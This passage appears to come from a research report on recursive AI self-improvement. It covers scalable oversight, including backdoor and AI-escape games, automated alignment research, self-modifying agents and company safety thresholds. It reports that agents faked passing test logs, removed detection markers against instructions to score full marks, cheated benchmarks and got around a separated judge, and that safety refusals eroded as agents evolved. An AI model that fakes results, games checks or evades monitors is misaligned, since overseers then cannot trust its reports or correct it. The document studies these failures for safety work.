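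Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and related both to a rating of its general ability. The last column below gives their estimates for a final system whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion | Both, but the overseers gain more | 13.5% |
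| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both, but the opponent gains more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | The overseer | 9.4% |

The result for debate is weaker than it looks, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other figures may be too pessimistic. They come from lines fitted to the ratings, and in the actual Backdoor Code games even the strongest opponents did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable opponents were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one. All the opponents were following instructions to deceive, so the games are weak evidence of how a model with its own reasons to deceive would behave.

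The estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight: each model that passes inspection oversees a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but creates more opportunities to fail.

Their formula shows when small steps help. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Each column assumes a different rating advantage for an overseer over an opponent of equal general ability, which measures how much easier the overseer's role is.

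| Number of steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 1,200-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 98.7% |
| 20 | Below 0.001% | 9.3% | 97.5% |
| 100 | Below 0.001% | 0.005% | 90.1% |

When the overseer has no advantage, dividing the climb in ability into smaller steps makes failure more likely. With a 400-point advantage, four steps are best, but even a vanishingly small step fails about 9% of the time. Christiano's induction therefore needs more than small steps, because overseeing a system also has to be much easier than deceiving an overseer of the same ability. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight with this property, preferably ones in which overseers also gain more from extra ability than their opponents do.

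They also consider what happens if developers repeat the whole process and any failure means permanent loss of control. If each repetition fails with probability *p* and repetitions are a time τ apart, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). If *p* is 1%, this chance falls to one half after 69 repetitions, which take nearly six years if they are monthly but less than three days if they are hourly.

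### Newer experiments with debate

More recent experiments suggest that oversight depends on how the overseer uses the help it gets, as well as on the size of the capability gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The debate helped the judge more than a single adviser did in three of five combinations of models. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two combinations, judges checked far less once they had a critique to read, and the debate had no effect. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

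The best oversight method may also change as the gap between overseer and system changes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative procedure, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers. If the pattern holds more widely, developers will need to know how far their overseer has fallen behind the system before they choose a procedure.

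*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people used debates to correct their mistakes but weaker AI judges did not. This result is less encouraging for fast self-improvement, because only an AI judge could keep up with changes that come every second. The evidence on AI judges is mixed, though, and some of them were only slightly weaker than the debaters. The debaters also argued for assigned positions, so the experiment didn't test how judges cope with a debater that searches for the most misleading claim it can defend.

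Leading companies may not be relying on any of these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no known documented case of a leading company using such a protocol in production.

### Handing alignment research to AI

Overseers may also have to invent new safeguards for each generation, and human researchers could be too slow. A leading proposal is to give AI more and more of the research. Automating AI research could widen or narrow what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Rohin Shah notes that Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to safety mentions the possibility that AI will speed up safety work as much as capabilities work. The paper treats this as a background assumption, and Shah objects to calling it the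 company's plan.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them handle the next generation. Carlsmith most fears that the first loop will take off while the second still depends on a few slow human researchers.

Carlsmith's target milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do research at this level, so somebody would probably have suitable AI for at least some time before a loss of control. If takeoff lasts only hours, that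 time might be too short to get much use out of it.

Carlsmith describes three main ways to fail. People may be unable to tell good research from bad. The AI may be scheming, or secretly working against them, and could then sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Or people may not provide enough time, computing power and staff. Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to the last problem and thinks developers will still have to restrain the growth of capabilities to make time.

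Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and less hopeful about conceptual questions that people can settle only by thinking about them. AI could start with the first kind and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the second, but a fast takeoff leaves little time for this. Companies have commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI's work across the sciences, but they might learn this too late in an intelligence explosion for it to help.

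As in AI research generally, the steps that AI can't speed up may limit how fast safety research goes. If 100 people still have to do 5% of a safety project that needs 1,000 researcher-years, their share takes six months however fast the AI is. Carlsmith suggests that people could let automated research continue while they evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. That removes the delay, but safety then depends on people noticing the problem in time, as it does with the programmers' pause button.

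*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain much like IDA. Agent *N* helps produce the evidence that Agent *N* + 1 isn't scheming, and Agent *N* + 1 does the same for its successor. Proponents hope each gap in ability will stay small enough for the older agent to do the necessary research. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the chain could fail even if no agent schemes.

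Their main worry is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about a model's behaviour in the real world. If training rewards research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

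A second worry is that many pieces of evidence may share the same weakness. Suppose ten research papers support the safety of a new agent, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. An AI could write a thousand more papers that rely on it in a day without reducing that risk. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods such as debate do not handle this problem well, because they assume that separate judgements are easy to combine.

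### What automated researchers can do so far

Automated researchers already do well on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

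Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on new types of task, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Anthropic's production system, it brought no significant improvement. The agents also looked for ways to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

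*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this work to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. The agents' methods reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For the seven behaviours on which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could try roughly 150 methods, while the 28 researchers couldn't revise theirs. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which a monitoring system found cheating.

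One of their trials resembles a single link in the chain from one agent to the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. On the ten behaviours, the resulting model came close to the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This is good evidence that AI can help correct known faults in another model. But people chose the faults and the tests beforehand, and after a large jump in ability, the dangerous fault may be one that nobody has written a test for.

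### Safety that improves with computing power

*The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should improve as developers give them more computing power. Its title responds to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that the AI methods which make the best use of growing computing power tend to outperform others in the long run. Debate could be such a safety method if longer and deeper debates give the judge better grounds for a decision. Another example is Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that estimates the risk of an action and should get closer to the correct probability the longer it computes.

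This works only if the result that a method approaches with unlimited computing power is safe. A comment on the essay gives an example where extra computing power can do harm if it goes only to the system under training. When developers train a model against a second model that predicts people's ratings, the predicted rating keeps rising, but the quality of the answers eventually falls. A larger rating model reduces the gap between predicted rating and actual quality, so giving the overseer more computing power helps.

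The overseer also has to improve fast enough to limit the total risk across all rounds. Suppose its failure rate starts at 1% per round and halves whenever its computing power grows tenfold. If developers give it ten times as much computing power in each new round, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their sum stays below 2% however many rounds follow. The error budget for statistical tests limits total risk in the same way. But the tenth round would need a billion times as much computing power as the first, and a system that improves by rewriting its own software could reach that round long before anyone had built the hardware.

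## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers have now built AI agents that change themselves repeatedly, so we can compare the theory of gates and overseers with how real systems behave. An agent here is a language model and the ordinary program that gives it tools, instructions and a memory. Most of these agents rewrite the program but not the model. They usually get better at their tasks, but several have also become less safe, even though nobody was attacking them.

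### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with test results. Their first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed, and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. The system then repeats five steps:

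1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants but giving every agent some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
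5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

This gate is much looser than the statistical ones described earlier, because it checks only that an agent still works. Zhang and colleagues made it loose deliberately, since a poor agent may lead to a good one. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered the score.

After 80 new agents had been made, the best one solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built a tool for editing single passages, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress soon levelled off, which suggests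 that the later agents were better at improving agents.

The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to The Decoder, cost about $22,000. The system worked on two new agents at a time, so each took about eight hours.

The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and little access to the web. They could edit only their own code, not the rules for choosing parents or keeping agents. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine* by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, people supervised the work and the archive records every change. But the supervisors didn't approve each change. This kind of supervision, like Lenat's morning reviews of Eurisko, works only while changes come slowly.

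### A perfect score without a solution

The language model sometimes faked its tool use. For example, it wrote a log that showed every software test passing, though it had never run the tests. Sakana AI explains that this log then became part of the model's input, so the model later treated its code as having passed.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. They gave each agent a score of up to 2 for avoiding invented tool use, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored 2 without solving it, because it had removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone.

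This agent was only two changes away from the original, so only an extremely strict limit on the number of changes would have prevented it. A statistical gate would also have accepted the change, because the measured gain was large and repeatable. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. They discovered the problem by reading the record of changes. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have preferred the cheating agent to the honest one, just as Lenat at first admired Eurisko's heuristic H59.

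### Four ways to lose safety

Agents can also become less safe without gaming any measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They tested four parts of an agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). They also tried simple remedies, such as telling an agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

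| What changed | System | Effect on safety | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero models, which train on tasks they set themselves | Every model became less safe | One model's share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75% |
| Memory | A coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, after three rounds | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools the agent made | Eight leading models | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average | Not tested |
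| Tools from the internet | Six models | The best refused only 7.3% of malicious tools | 69.0% |
| Workflow | A coding system using Qwen2.5-72B, after 20 rounds | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | 13.1% |

The workflow result is the hardest to foresee. The optimised system made three attempts at each request and chose the best. This is sensible for ordinary programming, but when a request was harmful, the system tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which could also be the most dangerous. A reviewer who read the new workflow would probably have seen nothing wrong with it.

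The evidence is uneven. Shao and colleagues didn't measure the safety of the tools before any self-improvement, so the tool results show that agents make and accept insecure tools, but not that their safety declines over time. The workflow experiment began with a system that already complied with most harmful requests. The memory experiment is more convincing because the same model refused nearly every harmful request without the accumulated memories.

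Safety also declined at different rates. In the self-training experiments, it fell gradually over 200 steps, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and learned from this to hand out refunds.

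Gradual decline and sudden collapse require different checks. A gate can detect a gradual decline only by comparing each version with the original, not just with the previous one. The same is true of abilities that grow a little each day. A sudden collapse is easy to detect with either comparison, but a developer who tests only every tenth round may leave an unsafe agent running for nine rounds.

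### Measuring drift from the starting point

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a set of safeguards that compares each version with the original. They tested it on a modest form of self-improvement, in which the small language model Qwen3-8B keeps the same weights but answers a question, receives feedback and tries again, for up to 20 cycles.

After each cycle, a "goal drift index" measures how far the new answer has moved from the first one. It combines four differences, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

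Index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

"Distribution" here means the statistical pattern of recent answers. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and a limit of 0.44 using a small set of trial runs in which people had labelled the drift. If the four differences are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the index is 0.367 and the process may continue.

Meaning can contribute at most 0.38 to the index under these weights, so an answer's meaning could change as much as the scale allows and the index would still stay below the limit if nothing else changed. In practice the other differences would probably grow too. The index also measures change rather than harm, so replacing a wrong answer with a right one counts as drift.

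A separate set of checks covers explicit constraints. For example, code must be valid Python and avoid forbidden libraries, and factual answers must not contain inventions. The process stops when any of these conditions holds:

- The drift index exceeds its limit.
- A cycle satisfies none of the constraints.
- The estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high.
- Quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
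- The process reaches the maximum number of cycles.

All five rules apply per cycle and none uses a clock, so they would work the same whether cycles were a day or a millisecond apart. The improvements counter of 2001 also had this advantage, but it did not account for the size of each change. The drift index does, at least for changes that show in the answers.

Sahoo and colleagues ran 63 tasks of each of three types:

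| Task type | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Answering truthfully | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Truthfulness improved least and accounted for all the violations, more than half of which were fabrications. A program can easily check whether code is valid, but it is much harder to check whether a fluent answer is true. The lack of violations in the other two areas may therefore partly reflect how simple the constraints were.

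The main weakness of the experiment is that Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same tasks without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. They also report the share of tasks that settled before the last cycle inconsistently, as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The drift index was flat or falling on most tasks, but it tended to rise on 68 of the 189, and 20 cycles are too few to show where it would end up. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. If the original system already has bad goals, the index will measure only how far the system moves away from them.

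### A check that was wrong 91% of the time

All these safeguards assume that the check stays reliable. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that write programs to control robots and save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. In some experiments the agents practised in simulation and had to decide for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, describes an agent that wrote and saved a program to verify its successes. This verifier approved 699 attempts, 91% of which had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two comparable runs without the verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to show how much of the gap the verifier caused.

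A saved error can do more damage than a single bad decision because later versions of the agent build on it. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot verifiers, one mistake can affect the training data, the ranking of candidates, the reward and the action a robot takes.

 

The same thing happens without robots. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had AI models answer questions about medical images and check their own answers over five rounds. In cases that began with a wrong answer, the cumulative rate of false approvals reached 88%. A better checking method cut it to 43%.

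Luo and colleagues conclude that developers must revalidate a check whenever the system it covers changes. A detector that recognises a clumsy robot's failures may miss the subtler failures of a skilled one. If a robot gets a new gripper, a force limit that was safe for the old one may be unsafe. They recommend recording which version of the system each check was tested on, and treating the check as out of date once the system changes. They inferred this from the failures they reviewed, and nobody has yet tested it over several generations of a self-improving robot.

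A system that revises its own verifier must not be the one to decide whether the new version is better. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that a revised verifier may accept more updates without being better. One solution is to test it on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Luo and colleagues describe an agent, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that can replace its evaluator only if the new one does better on such a set.

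A judge needs protection even when it is separate from the agents. Wang and colleagues separated the two in their main simulated experiments, but some agents got around this, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

Revalidation also takes time. When a language model controlled a real robot directly, a typical attempt lasted 12.8 minutes. At that rate, checking a new verifier with 100 attempts would take about 21 hours, and any further changes would have to wait until the check was done.

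### Newer agents and the limits of the evidence

Several newer agents can change more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine could. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, rewrites its own tools while it is working on a task. HyperAgents can also edit the part that proposes improvements, and VERSE revises the instructions and tools of its own improver. In a further system, AIDE², researchers let an improved agent take over the job of improving agents. Luo and colleagues give results that show whether a self-improved improver does better than a fixed one:

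| System | Measure | Fixed improver | Self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents | Score for designing a simulated robot's rewards | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| VERSE | Software tasks solved | 39.20% | 41.05% |
| AIDE² | Final grade | 0.782 | 0.780 |

Only HyperAgents shows a large benefit. VERSE's small gain comes from one run per condition, and AIDE² shows no difference. So there is some evidence that self-improvement can compound, but not that it does so reliably.

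Strict gates often helped these agents improve. VERSE found nothing better than its starting version until it could test its changes by running them. In another experiment, a robot agent that accepted every revision got worse within a few rounds, while one that accepted only revisions that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. *Veritas* (2026), a system that builds verifiers for other agents, kept only four of 32 proposed edits. But passing a gate doesn't guarantee progress. Luo and colleagues also cite a simulated robot that never succeeded at its task in 123 rounds of changes, even though the adopted changes passed their tests.

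The experiments show that safety can fail after three, 20 or 60 rounds of changes, so developers can't assume that trouble will appear only after thousands. They provide much weaker evidence that agents can stay safe over long runs. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents they generated, but if each change had a 1% chance of introducing such behaviour, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing none in 80 changes.

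These experiments provide almost no evidence about very short intervals between changes. Cycles last from minutes to hours, largely because a language model has to write each change and then try it out. No system proposed changes much faster than its developers could test them, so nobody has observed what happens when a long queue of untested changes builds up and there is pressure to skip the tests.

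The experiments also lack large jumps, since the underlying model usually stays fixed and most gains are modest. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points over 80 new agents, an average of less than half a point each. The closest thing to a jump came when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best self-improved agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 50% to 59.5%, but the original agent's score fell slightly, from 20% to 19%, so testing the new model only in the original agent would not have predicted the gain.

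Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by letting future agents rewrite the programs that train their own models. Sakana AI has since founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Riethmüller reports in *AIs that program themselves* that the laboratory's four-phase plan extends to fully autonomous AI research.

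## Company rules tied to the pace of AI research

The companies that build the leading AI models are running a far larger experiment in self-improvement than any of these research groups. AI now writes most of their code, although people still direct most of the research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for strengthening their safeguards once AI speeds up or takes over this research beyond a stated point. These rules explicitly depend on measuring speed, so they can protect people only if the company knows how fast its research is moving and has time to act.

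### Three thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of such a pace is an improvement like the one from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

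Anthropic sets a lower threshold. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

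Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. The first applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but Google gives no number. The second applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

| | OpenAI (Critical level) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed that triggers the rule | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | "Substantially" above historical rates |
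| Ability that triggers the rule | A superhuman research scientist | AI that could replace all research staff | AI that could replace any research team |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Internal governance bodies |
| Main consequence | Safeguards during development as well as on release | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests and reviewed risk reports | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |

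The same pace can therefore trigger one rule and not another. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, doubling the pace would cut it to ten weeks, which meets Anthropic's threshold but is far from OpenAI's threshold of four weeks. OpenAI's speed trigger is also slow to respond, because the faster pace has to last before it counts. If that took three months at five times the 2024 pace, the field would make 15 months' worth of progress, or about three generations, before the rule applied.

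Company rules are often vague about what must happen once a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that a Critical model needs. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which GPT-5.5's safety documentation listed no outside evaluator. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at either level or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It doesn't require one for further development, so it could train a more capable successor before completing the safety case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

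Anthropic's first policy was stricter than its current one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, says the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also aims to match stricter safeguards when it is confident that other leading developers have them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

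### The companies' case for waiting

A company that adopts its strictest safeguards today accepts their drawbacks long before it may need them. If the safeguards slow research by 10% and the danger is five years away, the company loses half a year's research by adopting them now. Google uses this reasoning to choose how well to protect its models against theft, on a five-level scale developed by the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 4 for AI that can replace a research team but only level 3 for AI that accelerates research. It expects the acceleration to depend partly on the company's working methods, which a thief would not get by copying the model, and it treats slower innovation as a reason against higher security.

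Competition strengthens this case. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could do less safety research. Waiting also lets companies learn more about their systems before choosing safeguards.

Thresholds have led to action in at least one other area, cyberattacks. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the dangerous levels. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical level in this area. It had come to that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that this evidence and rapid progress in the company's internal research had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

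Waiting to build safeguards is only worthwhile if they are still ready in time. Google therefore uses "alert thresholds" to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, and may move them or test more often if progress speeds up. How early the warning must come depends on the pace of research. If a safeguard takes six months to build, the warning has to come six months' worth of progress before the dangerous level. If research becomes twice as fast, those six months will contain what used to be a year's worth of progress, and if it becomes ten times as fast, five years' worth. So a company has to estimate how fast its research could become before it can set the thresholds.

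### Measuring the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's pace is the best documented because the company let outsiders study it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

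The published case rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of doing the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is well inside the confidence interval, so eleven weeks with private data weren't enough to settle whether the pace had doubled.

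METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it is very unsure of this figure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts about the calculation. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. On the other hand, the calculation could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

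The assessments from the second half of 2026 show how hard it was to say when Anthropic crossed its own line:

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Anthropic's research is faster, but by less than a factor of two, according to its August report |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates at least 1.5 times the earlier pace |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
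| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it may soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates about twice the earlier pace |
| 9 November | Anthropic thinks its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall progress |

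Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The crossing may have come much earlier. METR calculated that the private figures behind the August report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. If they had, Anthropic announced the crossing almost four months late, after nearly eight months' worth of progress at the old rate.

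Some delay is unavoidable when the evidence is a trend. Suppose an index normally rises by ten points a year, and each model's score has a standard error of two points. If the pace doubles, it takes nearly seven months for the gain between two scores to exceed the normal gain by a statistically significant amount. By then the company has made 13 months' worth of progress at the normal pace. If the pace rises tenfold, the change is detectable after about three weeks, but by then the company has made more than seven months' worth of progress.

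Anthropic's rule sensibly handles this by covering a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. But outsiders have to trust the company about what it expects. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence for a speed threshold could accelerate AI development.

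Public models are a poor substitute for this evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A company could act sooner by changing the burden of proof. OpenAI treated crossing its cyber threshold as a serious possibility once it could no longer rule it out. If Anthropic applied the same standard to the pace of research, a confidence interval that reached 2.8 would trigger the rule, and the company would no longer need to debate whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

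### Who does the research

Some measurements track how much of the research AI does rather than how fast the research progresses. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a weakness in evidence meant to warn of dangerous AI. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that advanced systems might manipulate evidence about their own safety.

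The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any doubling would have to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI assists researchers far more than it works alone.

Those staff also gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed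 with the February report that the risk was very low, but did not agree that the survey showed this.

Two other measures show the same trend. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In an internal test, Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

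Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

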